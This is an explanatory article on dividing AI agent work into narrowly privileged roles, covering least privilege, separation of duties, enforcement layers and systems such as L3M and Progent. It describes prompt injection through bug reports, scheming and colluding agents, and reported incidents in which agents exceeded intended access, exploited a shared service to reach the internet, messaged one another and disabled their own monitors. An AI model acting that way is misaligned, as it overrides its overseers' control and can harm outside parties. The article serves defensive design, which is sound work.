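# Narrowly Privileged Roles for AI Agents as a Safeguard against Scheming and Compromise

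## What it means to divide AI work into narrow roles

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools to do things like open files, run programs, send email or make payments. It usually takes many steps without a person approving each one. Companies often give a single agent all the access a job requires. For example, an agent that maintains software might use one account to read complaints from the public, change the code and publish the new version. If that agent makes a bad mistake, an outsider gains control of it, or it turns out to have aims of its own, the damage can extend to everything the account can reach.

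One remedy is to divide the job among several agents and give each access only to its own part. If the division works, no single agent can cause serious harm. Organisations have long divided work among people for this reason, and engineers have divided it among programs since at least the 1970s. It is less clear whether the method works for AI models, because several agents may be copies of one model and text written by a stranger can redirect any of them.

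A privilege here is a software-enforced permission to read, change or trigger something. A role is one part of a divided task, with its own privileges, inputs and outputs. For example, a team might ship a program with the help of four agents. The reader turns each bug report from outside users into a short ticket. The writer changes the code to fix the bug. The reviewer approves or rejects the change. The releaser builds the approved version and signs it with the team's signing key, a secret code that marks a release as genuine, so that users' computers will install it.

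| Role | Takes in | May change or trigger | Cannot touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Bug reports from anyone | Tickets | The code, the key |
| Writer | Tickets, the code | A proposed change | Approvals, the key |
| Reviewer | The proposed change | An approval or a rejection | The code, the key |
| Releaser | Approved changes | The build and its signature | The code, approvals |

### Least privilege and separation of duties

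Two rules govern a split like this one. Least privilege gives a role only the access its current task needs. Separation of duties requires two or more roles for a sensitive action, so that no role can complete it alone, even one that needs all the access it has.

A team can follow either rule and break the other. Suppose the releaser can only sign releases. That satisfies least privilege, since signing is its job, but the releaser could still sign any program it chose. Now suppose that a release needs both the reviewer's approval and the releaser's signature, but the reader's account can, through an oversight, open the customer database. No role can ship software alone, but the reader can still leak every customer's data. To prevent that, the team has to remove the reader's access to the database, since further separating the reviewer and releaser would not help.

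### Where the two rules come from

Separation of duties is older than computers. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction goes into two accounts, so a false entry in one leaves the books out of balance. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* describes another check, in which a business counts its stock and cash and compares them with the ledger. Such checks work much better when one person keeps the ledger and another minds the stock, because a thief then needs an accomplice.

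In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting stored information. One is least privilege, which they recommended because it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Another, separation of privilege, is closely related to separation of duties. A lock that needs two keys is more secure than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and then no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes and the controls on nuclear weapons work this way.

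Three more principles bear directly on agents. Fail-safe defaults means that a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a system tends to lock out someone who should have access and who soon complains, whereas a mistake in a system of prohibitions tends to let someone in unnoticed. Complete mediation means checking every access, every time. Least common mechanism means sharing as few components as possible between users, since anything shared may carry information from one to another. The remaining three principles are that a design should be simple, public and easy to use. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

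*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) brought the bookkeepers' practice into computer security. Most work in the field at the time dealt with secrecy, the US Department of Defense's main concern, but businesses worry more about whether their records are accurate. As a Purdue University lecture on the paper explains, Clark and Wilson let users alter data only through constrained procedures, such as double-entry bookkeeping, and required duties to be separated.

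Both rules are now standard controls in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control AC-6, least privilege, allows users, and processes acting for them, only the access that their assigned tasks require. Control AC-5, separation of duties, requires an organisation to document which duties need separating and set access to match. It addresses the abuse of legitimately held privileges, and NIST says it reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", a qualification that is important for AI agents.

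NIST also notes that breaches of separation can span several systems, so an organisation has to look at all of them together. This makes AC-5 harder to audit than least privilege, which an auditor can check one account at a time. To tell whether any account could finish a sensitive action alone, the auditor has to know what every account can do.

P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a framework for managing risk in the software supply chain, applies AC-5 to a situation much like that of the four agents by removing contracted developers' privilege to move code they wrote into production. According to the same entry, separation also prevents collusion, which seems too strong. Dividing the work means that a wrongdoer needs a partner, but the two can still collude.

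Almost all guidance for AI agents includes least privilege, but separation of duties appears less consistently. Researchers, AI developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 drew up ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The first is a strict form of least privilege, under which an agent's access should change with its task and any increase needs explicit authorisation. Separation of duties is not among the ten, although one principle covers failures that arise when agents interact, an area where practice is still at an early stage.

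Six national cyber agencies from five countries went further in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They tell organisations to codify separation of duties through roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", which respectively hand out work, take in information and act on it. Moderate-stakes actions need approval from several agents, and high-stakes actions also need a human's approval. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice would rule out the releaser, because a signing key is highly sensitive.

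Microsoft gave more practical advice in July 2026. It recommends matching roles to the smallest meaningful units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, and assigning reading and writing to different roles or tools when a job involves both gathering evidence and fixing problems. Actions like deleting or exporting data should need an extra approval. Microsoft also describes how an agent can end up with too much access. A team gives it a broad "Reader" role because the first use looks read-only. When the agent later has to fix the problems it finds, the team grants it more access than intended and moves on. Several roles that each look reasonable can also combine into a chain with serious effects, so Microsoft recommends analysing their permissions together.

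### Four threats

Saltzer and Schroeder's phrase "accident, deception, or breach of trust" describes fairly well how a single agent can go wrong. It does not cover a fourth threat, because that threat involves more than one agent.

Agents can do damage through honest mistakes. The writer might fix one bug and introduce another that deletes users' files, or the releaser might sign last week's build. Agents also make a less familiar kind of mistake, reaching the stated goal in a way nobody wanted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Dividing the roles helps to the extent that the reviewer notices what the writer missed.

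A compromised role is one that an outsider steers, usually through prompt injection, which is text planted in an agent's input to make it follow the outsider's instructions. The reader is the most exposed of the four roles, since anyone can file a bug report. With the privileges in the table, it can do little damage directly, but it can write false tickets that the writer will read. In February 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, someone reportedly exploited an AI with a similarly harmless-sounding job, sorting incoming bug reports for Cline, a maker of coding agents, and an unauthorised public release of Cline's software followed. Cline reported that the release delivered no malicious code.

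A scheming agent pursues its own aims while hiding them from its overseers. It can do this without planted text, so the releaser, which never reads anything from the public, is as plausible a schemer as the reader. It can also wait for a good opportunity to act. The six agencies warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation and that some AI systems have hidden their intentions, so passing tests is weaker evidence that an agent is not scheming than that it is not careless. What a lone schemer could do depends on its role. A scheming writer could slip a flaw into an otherwise useful change and hope that the reviewer approves it. A scheming reviewer could approve bad work or block good work, but it could not write the flaw itself. A scheming releaser could try to sign something that nobody had approved.

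If several roles are scheming, they can collude, meaning that two or more of them jointly break a rule that each should uphold against the other. If the writer plants a flaw and the reviewer knowingly approves it, every step looks correct from outside. NIST's phrase "without collusion" leaves this case open. The likelihood of collusion among AI agents is disputed, and Eric Drexler, an AI safety researcher, has argued that designers can make it unlikely.

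These threats can overlap. An outsider who controls only the reader may also gain control of the writer if a ticket includes text from a malicious report. Both roles would then have failed together without either one scheming.

### How many roles have to fail

Minimal cut sets, a concept from failure analysis, make it easier to state how strong a split is. A minimal cut set is a group of roles whose joint failure is enough to cause a given harm, when the failure of only some of them would not be. The harm occurs exactly when the failed roles include at least one whole minimal cut set. A role counts as failed whether its agent makes a mistake, falls under outside control or schemes.

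Suppose the harm is that users install a properly signed release containing malicious code. If the signing software signs whatever the releaser submits, there are two minimal cut sets. One is {releaser}, because the releaser can submit a program of its own. The other is {writer, reviewer}, because an honest releaser will submit whatever the reviewer has approved. The group {reader, writer, reviewer} could also cause the harm, but it is not minimal, because the writer and reviewer can do so without the reader.

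Although four agents share the work, the releaser can still do the worst thing alone. If the team changes the signing software to sign only builds made from the exact code the reviewer approved, the releaser can no longer do it alone, but the writer and reviewer still can together. To raise the number of agents needed from two to three, the team could add a second reviewer whose approval the software also requires.

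The cut sets depend on the harm. Bug reports often contain private data from users' machines. If the reader can send messages to the internet, {reader} is a minimal cut set for leaking that data, however carefully the team has guarded the release. Removing the reader's internet access, an application of least privilege, closes this path.

If every minimal cut set for a harm has at least two members, no single mistake, compromised role or schemer can cause it unless the failure spreads. To protect against two colluding roles, the team needs every set to have at least three members. But the size of a cut set doesn't determine how likely its members are to fail together. If the writer and the reviewer each fail in one case out of a hundred, and their failures are independent, both fail in one case out of ten thousand. If they always fail in the same cases, both fail in one out of a hundred,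 and the reviewer adds no protection. Failures are correlated when they coincide more often than they would if they were independent, and this is a serious worry when one model fills both roles.

### Why a prompt is not a boundary

All of this assumes that each role really lacks the access marked as denied in the table. The easiest way to create a reviewer is to write "You are the reviewer; do not edit the code" at the top of an agent's instructions and leave its account permissions unchanged. The agent can then still edit the code, so the restriction depends entirely on the agent following the instruction.

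*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su et al., 2025) traces the weakness to an old problem. Computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and many software vulnerabilities come from data that ends up acting as a program. The distinction is even less clear in a language model, because text both directs the model's work and is the material it works on. The team's instructions and a stranger's bug report both reach the model as text.

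The cyber agencies describe a case in which an organisation gives an agent the job of installing security patches and permission to write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider openly asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The weakness of relying on instructions is clearer with a scheming agent, which follows them only as far as it chooses. Microsoft lists reliance on prompts, or on the assurance that "the agent will only do X", among the common pitfalls. A prompt that clearly describes the job probably still prevents many honest mistakes.

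A role becomes a boundary when an enforcement layer, which is ordinary software outside the model, grants or refuses each action. To sign a build, the releaser's model sends a request to the signing software and does not handle the key itself. The software identifies the account that sent the request, checks that the account may sign and that the reviewer has approved this exact version, then signs or refuses and records the result. The wording of a bug report cannot change the outcome of these checks, because the software does not interpret the report.

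For this to work, each role needs its own account. Microsoft warns that agents that share credentials leave no record of which agent did what, and that revoking one agent's access becomes slow and incomplete. The system must also check permissions at every request, as the principle of complete mediation requires. The cyber agencies describe systems that check permissions only at start-up, which lets an attacker keep using an approval that should have expired. Microsoft wants each tool to check permissions again itself rather than trust the program that passed on the request.

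An enforcement layer cannot determine whether a permitted action is a good idea. If the reviewer approves a malicious change, the signing software signs it because the approval is valid. The layer also has an administrator, and anyone who can rewrite its rules could alone cause any harm those rules prevent. The agencies therefore say that no agent should be able to change its own privileges, and NIST recommends in AC-5 that the people who manage access should not also manage the audit.

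## Giving each role only the access it needs

An enforcement layer can't restrict agents more than the permissions it checks. If the signing software accepts requests from every account in the company, it will sign for the reader agent too. To keep each of the four agents to its own part, the team has to tell them apart, decide what each may do and check every request against that decision. It also has to control what happens when one agent creates another.

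### Identity, token and check

Each agent has its own account, and a person or a supervising agent records what that account may do. This record is the agent's grant. The grant for the agent that reads bug reports might allow it only to read the bug-report inbox and create tickets.

When the agent starts work, the system issues tokens that match the access it was granted. A token is a piece of data that the agent must present to use a resource and cannot make for itself. Each token has a scope, such as one folder or a short list of websites, and often an expiry time. These limit what a thief could do with the token and for how long. Expiry also removes access that nobody remembers granting.

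The enforcement layer compares each tool call with the token. It has to check the call's details as well as the tool's name, because a token for changing one copy of the code should not work on another copy, even though the agent uses the same tool for both.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that follows these steps closely. An L3M agent cannot edit its own grant. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each kind of access in the grant. The file token lists the folders the agent may use, and the network token lists the sites it may contact. The model sees only the tools that its tokens cover, so an agent without network access has no web tool to call. When an agent calls a tool, the tool passes the token to the component that deals with the operating system, and that component checks the scope again. Retiring an agent deletes its grant, and nothing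 can run under its name afterwards.

The team wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. A tool that creates its own token does not compile, so agents can write new tools for themselves without gaining more access. For example, an agent that often searches a project for unfinished work can write a program to do the search. The program must declare which kinds of access it uses, and it runs with the tokens the agent already holds.

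Eisenach and colleagues assume that prompt injection will sometimes succeed completely. The access granted to an agent limits the damage, but some grants still allow a lot of it. For example, an agent that can read a secret key and publish files can publish the key without failing any check.

### Delegation down a tree of agents

Agents often create other agents to help them. The writer might start one helper to search the code and another to run tests. If a helper could have more access than the writer, the writer could get around its own limits by creating a helper. The usual rule is therefore that a child agent gets no more access than its parent has.

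L3M applies the rule when a parent asks to create a child. It compares the grant requested for the child with the parent's own grant, which is recorded in a central ledger. If the request exceeds the parent's grant in any respect, L3M refuses it rather than trimming it to fit. The parent also lends the child part of its own budget of model calls, and it cannot lend more than it has left. Some parents may create only short-lived children, which L3M retires as soon as the call that started them returns.

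Eisenach and colleagues prove that authority stays bounded however deep the tree grows. Write G(a) for the grant that the ledger records for agent a, and read ≤ as "allows nothing beyond". The simplest bound would be that every descendant d of a root agent satisfies

G(d) ≤ G(root).

This is false even for the root's own children. Every agent has some branches, or working copies of the code, that come with its name, and its recorded grant does not list them. A child can receive access to its parent's branches. Suppose the writer is a root whose grant lists only the main project, and it lets its test helper read the writer's own branch. The helper's grant now contains an entry that the writer's grant lacks, although the helper can do nothing that the writer cannot. Eisenach and colleagues give a formal counterexample of this kind and prove a corrected bound:

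G(d) ≤ G(root) + Own(a₁) + … + Own(aₙ).

Here a₁ to aₙ are the ancestors of d, from the root down to its parent, and Own(a) is the access to branches and mail that comes with a's name. The correction is small because it adds only the ancestors' own workspaces and mail permissions.

The theorem covers any ledger that the agents could produce on their own, but it stops applying once a person issues a new grant, since a person can grant anything. It also does not guarantee that an agent's access stays within that of each of its ancestors. Grants can change after an agent starts, and L3M checks a new grant against the issuer's own access, so a grandparent can give a grandchild something that the parent does not have.

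The proof covers only the check on grants, and it assumes that the Lean compiler, the operating system and several other programs work correctly. The build process prevents agents from forging tokens, but nobody has proved that it always does. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the separate checks together make the system secure, but they acknowledge that they have not proved this. Their argument does not cover an agent whose grant includes an unrestricted command line.

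Under the narrowing rule, if one coordinating agent creates the reader, writer, reviewer and releaser, its own grant must contain everything those four need. The coordinator could then write a change, approve it and sign it, so {coordinator} is a minimal cut set by itself. Narrowing authority down a tree enforces least privilege below the root but does not separate duties at the root. To keep the duties separate, a person or ordinary software has to start the roles from separate grants. L3M permits this, because its root grants come from people, and its staged builds give writing and running code to different agents.

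### The confused deputy

A role with little access can still do harm if it can get a role with more access to act for it. Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

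The compiler was using one set of permissions for two purposes and could not specify which purpose a particular write served. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a thing and give permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of just its name. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no capability for it to give. The compiler uses the user's capability to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics.

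Eisenach and colleagues describe prompt injection as the same problem with a model as the deputy. Among the four agents, the releaser is an obvious candidate if it signs whatever another agent asks it to sign. The reader cannot access the key, but it can send the releaser a request, and the signing software will then receive a valid request from the releaser. The team can prevent this by requiring every request to include an approval token for that exact version of the code. Only the reviewer can issue such a token, so the reader cannot make a valid request by itself.

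The writer is harder to protect. Its job is to change code in response to bug tickets. A ticket grants no permissions, so the writer uses its own. A compromised reader can write a false ticket, and the writer may respond by making a harmful change to files it is allowed to edit. Capabilities limit which files the writer can change, but they cannot establish whether the bug is real. Eisenach and colleagues use a distinction from earlier work by Miller and Shapiro between what a program is permitted to do and what it can cause. The reader is not permitted to change the code, but it can cause a change by writing a ticket, and a list of each role's permissions would not show this.

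### Splitting exposed code from privileged code

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has to exchange data with people before verifying who they are, and it also needs powerful permissions to log users in. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos and colleagues, 2003) explains how OpenSSH's developers divided the program. One process, with almost no access, handles the data from unverified users. Another keeps the powerful permissions and accepts only a short list of requests from the first. Someone who exploits a bug in the first process gains little beyond the ability to send those requests.

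Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is based on, has a similar split. The code that interprets web pages runs in a restricted process and has to ask a more privileged process for access to files. This suits browsers because interpreting pages from strangers takes a lot of complicated code, which tends to contain mistakes.

The reader's position is much like that of the exposed process in OpenSSH. The writer is less like OpenSSH's privileged process, which is small enough for a person to examine and answers a fixed set of requests. The writer is a large model that reads prose, so no one can list in advance everything a ticket might lead it to do. The releaser is closer to OpenSSH's design, if the signing software accepts only one kind of request.

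The split also makes the privileged side a target. An attacker who controls the exposed process can send every request on the permitted list, in any order, and look for one that the privileged process handles badly.

### Why an agent's needs are hard to write down

OpenSSH's developers could list the requests in advance because they knew what the program would do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is much harder for agents. A phone app usually has a fixed set of functions, so its developer can choose the permissions it needs, and an outsider can check that choice against the code. An agent has no fixed program to inspect. It works out what to do from a request in ordinary language, and the next request may call for something quite different.

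In one example, a user asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box, but it needs nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write anything, but it has now read a page that strangers can edit. If software uses the agent's whole history to work out the new permissions, text on that page could influence them. Erasing the history is safer, but the agent then loses what it has learned.

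An agent should sometimes change its plans because of what it discovers. While summarising issue 745, it may find that the issue depends on another one and sensibly decide to read that too. But an instruction planted on the page by a stranger reaches the agent in the same way. Telling the two apart depends on where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents are poor at tracking the source of text.

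Where a system checks an agent's actions also matters. An agent that operates a browser by clicking and typing issues actions such as "click at this position", and a rule about screen positions is useless for security. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss a system that instead checks the browser's messages to the website, which show whether a click will post a comment or delete a project.

Permissions also tend to accumulate, as with Microsoft's read-only agent that later gains the ability to fix the problems it finds. Teams have a steady reason to loosen access because restrictions visibly reduce what agents can do. L3M's agents, for example, completed fewer benchmark tasks without a command line.

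### Rules that change with the task

An agent's permissions can change as its needs change, provided that untrusted text cannot widen them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea through a list of rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything from outside. Ordinary software then checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows.

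As the agent learns more, the language model proposes changes to the rules. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. In the list, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service.

| What has just happened | Proposed change to the rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Allow a search for Alice's email | Starting rules |
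| The agent reads the to-do list | Add reading recent emails, finding the user's Slack name and posting to Slack | Expansion, which needs approval |
| The agent finds the Slack name | Allow posts to that name only | Narrowing, which takes effect automatically |
| The agent reads an email containing planted instructions | Add sending email to a stranger | Expansion, which the approver can refuse |

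Progent does not rely on a model to tell a narrowing from an expansion. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. A change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new rules allow no call that the old ones blocked. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, searches for a call that would break this condition. If it finds one, the change needs approval. Planted text may fool the model that proposes the change, but it has no effect on the solver. Between approvals, then, the agent's permissions can only shrink. L3M's theorem limits authority from parent to child, while Progent limits it from one step to the next.

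Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. Progent cut the attacks' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents did their tasks about as well as before. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests the approver accepted every expansion, so the results do not depend on a careful user. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion.

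Most of the improvement came from the first set of rules. Keeping those rules fixed throughout still lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. This is encouraging for narrow roles, since a role with a stable job could use rules that never change. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Handwritten rules stopped those attacks as well.

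Only 6% of the proposed changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person would have few to approve. People may still approve them too readily. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users accept about 93% of the permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that hostile text may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its restrictions. The solver exposes such a change, but someone still has to refuse it. The paper also notes that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people often fail to write.

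The tests offer less evidence about separated roles. Shi and colleagues tried Progent on a team of one coordinator and six specialists, where it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded. But they applied one set of rules to the whole team and did not test giving each agent its own rules, which Progent allows. Most of the tests also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than current agents.

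The tests also do not cover scheming. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker is an outsider who plants text. Progent would block a forbidden call whatever the agent's motive, but it cannot stop a scheming agent from misusing calls that its task requires. If the model that writes the rules is scheming, it could also make them too broad unless a person reviews the first rules.

### Access beyond the intended authority

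In two incidents in the summer of 2026, agents had more access than their operators intended. One took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff gave agents open internet access during a cybersecurity test, partly to let them download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

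The agents had permission to use the internet, and no technical rule limited that permission to downloading tools, so they acted without breaking out of their test environment. AISI also blames very difficult tasks, some of them wrongly configured, and a lack of monitoring designed for the test. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

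AISI now plans finer controls on network access and will require staff to justify granting it. A list of approved sites might not have prevented the most serious case, which took place on GitHub. A sensible list could well have included GitHub, because it hosts useful tools as well as other people's projects. An effective rule would have had to allow downloads from GitHub but forbid posting there.

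The agents at OpenAI had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service that supplied software packages and had internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents exploited flaws in the service to make it send internet requests for them. This closely fits Hardy's confused deputy, though OpenAI does not use the term. In July, agents went on to compromise parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

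The agents also used the package service to leave one another messages. At first they could do this without exploiting a flaw, because OpenAI had given many separate jobs the same write credentials for the service. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to share as little as possible between users applies here. OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new jobs in early July, but agents soon found other ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

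To find each agent's real limits, OpenAI would have had to trace what every reachable service could do on the agent's behalf. A list of the agent's own permissions would have shown "no internet access", which was correct but incomplete. OpenAI's new controls therefore restrict indirect routes through shared services, isolate the services themselves and prevent a compromised job from changing its own network limits. OpenAI still considers least privilege vital, but it now assumes that any single control may fail.

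Agents can also have access to the controls placed on them. In October 2026, two OpenAI agents working on internal coding jobs disabled or weakened the systems monitoring them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

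## Splitting one action between proposer, approver, executor and auditor

Narrow grants limit what each agent can reach, but they do not settle how many agents a release should require or what happens when one agent holds different permissions at different times. Computer scientists studied these questions for human employees long before AI agents existed. Most of their answers also apply to AI agents, because access-control software treats an account the same way whoever uses it.

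### Static and dynamic separation

Clark and Wilson illustrated separation of duties with a company buying goods. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, describes the purchase as four steps: ordering the goods, matching the invoice to the order, checking the delivery against the invoice, and authorising payment. Requiring a different employee for every step may be stricter than the company needs. It could instead require at least three people for the whole purchase and never let the person who placed an order authorise its payment.

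Clark and Wilson wanted different people involved because software can confirm that an invoice matches an order but cannot inspect the goods. If different people report on the order, the delivery and the payment, one person's false record will probably contradict another's true one. The signing software in the release example likewise cannot verify the bugs described in tickets.

Under static separation, a company assigns permissions in advance so that no small group can complete the task. Let P be the set of permissions that the task requires, and let perms(u) be the permissions of account u. Li and colleagues define a policy that requires at least k accounts. It holds if, for every group of k − 1 accounts,

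perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ P,

meaning that the group's combined permissions fall short of P. For k = 2, no single account may hold everything in P. Suppose a release needs permission to write, to approve and to sign, and three agents hold one permission each. No two of them have all three, so the policy holds for k = 3.

A releaser that acts automatically on every valid request adds less protection than it seems to. It increases the number of accounts that must take part in a release, which is what the static policy specifies, but not the number of roles that must fail for a malicious release to happen. The writer and the reviewer are still a minimal cut set, because a malicious release requires both of them to fail and no one else.

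Static separation can also fail when someone changes roles. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob orders goods and then moves to a job in which he authorises payments. He never holds both permissions at once, yet he can now authorise payment for his own order. Similarly, if a team switches an agent from writing changes to reviewing them, the agent can approve any of its own changes that are still awaiting review. The team can cancel the unfinished work when it makes the switch or keep a record of who did what.

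Dynamic separation relies on such a record. Anyone with the right permissions may perform any step, but nobody may perform two conflicting steps on the same purchase. Nash and Poland described a rule of this kind from commercial practice that the US military's standard access controls could not enforce by themselves. Dynamic separation suits agents well, since a team can give the same agent different jobs on different days. But the record must follow the agent across sessions. A common rule only stops a user from holding two conflicting roles in one session. Li and colleagues criticise it because the user can log out, log in again with the other role and finish the task alone. The problem is worse with agents, since a team can start a fresh copy of a model under a new account in seconds, and the record will then list two agents.

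Many systems implement separation by declaring certain roles mutually exclusive, so that no account can hold both. Li and colleagues stress that this is a means to separation but does not guarantee it. If the team makes writer and reviewer exclusive, then later lets the releaser approve urgent fixes without updating the list of exclusive roles, an account that holds both the writer and releaser roles can approve its own urgent fixes without breaking any rule.

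It is easy to check that accounts respect the exclusions, but checking that the exclusions achieve the intended separation is coNP-complete, even when every exclusion involves just two roles. This means that no known method is fast in every case. Testing the separation policy directly is also hard in general, but it is quick for small k. For k = 2, the software only has to compare each account's permissions with P. A team with a handful of agents should therefore probably test the policy directly after every change in permissions, instead of relying on a list of exclusive roles.

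### Whether the agents can finish the job

*A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) points out that enforcing separation rules helps to prevent fraud but may leave a task that nobody can complete without breaking the policy. A team in that position will be tempted to override the rules.

The workflow satisfiability problem asks whether the available users can finish a task within the rules. In the version given by Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012), in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, a plan π assigns a user π(s) to every step s. The plan is valid if each user has permission for the assigned step and the plan meets every constraint, such as

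π(propose) ≠ π(approve).

Suppose a release has four steps (propose, approve, execute and audit) and each needs a different agent. Agent A may propose or approve, B may only propose, C may execute or audit, and D may only execute. The only valid plan is for B to propose, A to approve, D to execute and C to audit. If A proposes because it is available, nobody can approve the change. A system can avoid this by checking before each assignment, given the steps already taken, that unused agents with the right permissions could still complete the rest, and refusing the assignment if they could not.

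There are up to nᵏ ways to assign n agents to k steps. With ten agents, four steps give 10,000 assignments, which a computer can check almost instantly, but thirty steps give 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Wang and Li prove in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* that deciding whether any assignment satisfies the rules is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. Part of the proof uses the puzzle of colouring the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that linked points never match. Each point represents a step, each colour a user, and each link a rule that two steps need different users. A fast method for workflows would therefore also solve the colouring puzzle quickly, and that puzzle is known to be hard.

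The hard cases in that proof have far more steps than users, which is rare in practice. Wang and Li show that the problem is manageable when there are few steps and each rule only requires two steps to have the same user or different users. A four-step release is therefore easy to handle. The problem could become hard again if a coordinating agent divides a job into hundreds of steps as it works.

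Releases also contain loops, since a reviewer may send a change back several times. Crampton and colleagues leave loops out of their definition. If the system treats each revision as a new task, an agent could write the first version and approve the second, which may consist mostly of its own code. The system therefore needs a single record of who did what across all revisions.

Wang and Li also consider rules about relationships. Close relatives are more likely to collude than strangers, so a company might bar them from approving each other's work. A team could likewise refuse an approver that runs on the same model as the proposer. Such rules make the problem harder to solve, but the added difficulty may be acceptable when there are few steps.

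They also ask whether a task can still finish when some users are absent. If the only reviewer is offline, or the team has suspended it on suspicion, releases stop. A spare reviewer solves this, but the writer can then cause harm with the help of either reviewer, so there are two minimal cut sets of two roles instead of one.

### One release, step by step

In the release example, the writer proposes, the reviewer approves and the releaser executes. The team adds an auditor, which can read the log of every action but can change only its own reports.

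The writer submits a change, and the system stores a copy that the writer can't edit. The system then computes the copy's hash, a short fingerprint that in practice differs between any two files that aren't identical. The reviewer reads the stored copy. If the reviewer approves it, the enforcement layer issues an approval containing the hash, the permitted action, an expiry time and a unique number.

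The releaser passes the approval to the signing software and asks it to sign. The software recomputes the hash of the code it is about to build. It refuses if the hashes differ, or if the approval has expired or already been used. Otherwise it marks the approval as used, builds the program and signs it. At each step the enforcement layer adds an entry to a log that no agent can edit. Later the auditor compares the signed releases with the approvals and reports any release that lacks one.

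The auditor acts after a release, so it cannot prevent a bad one. It can shorten the time a failure goes unnoticed, and it may deter a schemer that expects to lose its access if caught. But if the writer and reviewer collude, every signed release will have a matching approval, so an auditor that only compares records will find nothing wrong. The auditor would have to examine the code again to catch them.

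npm, the registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages, now offers a simpler split between proposing and approving. According to InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026), an automated pipeline can upload a finished package to a queue, and a human maintainer must pass a two-factor authentication challenge to release it. An agent that has taken over the pipeline could fill the queue but could not release anything from it. npm presents staging as an alternative to publishing directly, so a team that relies on it also needs to take away the pipeline's permission to publish.

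### What an approval has to specify

A reviewer that approves "the fix for the login bug" is approving a description rather than specific code. If the writer can change the code afterwards, it may do something else while still fitting that description. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects against a compromised agent only if the agent cannot produce it and it covers exactly the action that follows.

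European payment rules offer one precedent for tying an approval to an exact action. When someone pays online, the code that confirms the payment must be tied to the amount and the recipient, and the payer must see both. Changing either makes the code invalid. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent systems and could measure whether approvals were tied to actions in this way in eight. In four of those, the action could still change after approval. They also found that none of the ten produced a record of approval that an outsider could verify, which would limit any auditor who did not already trust the system.

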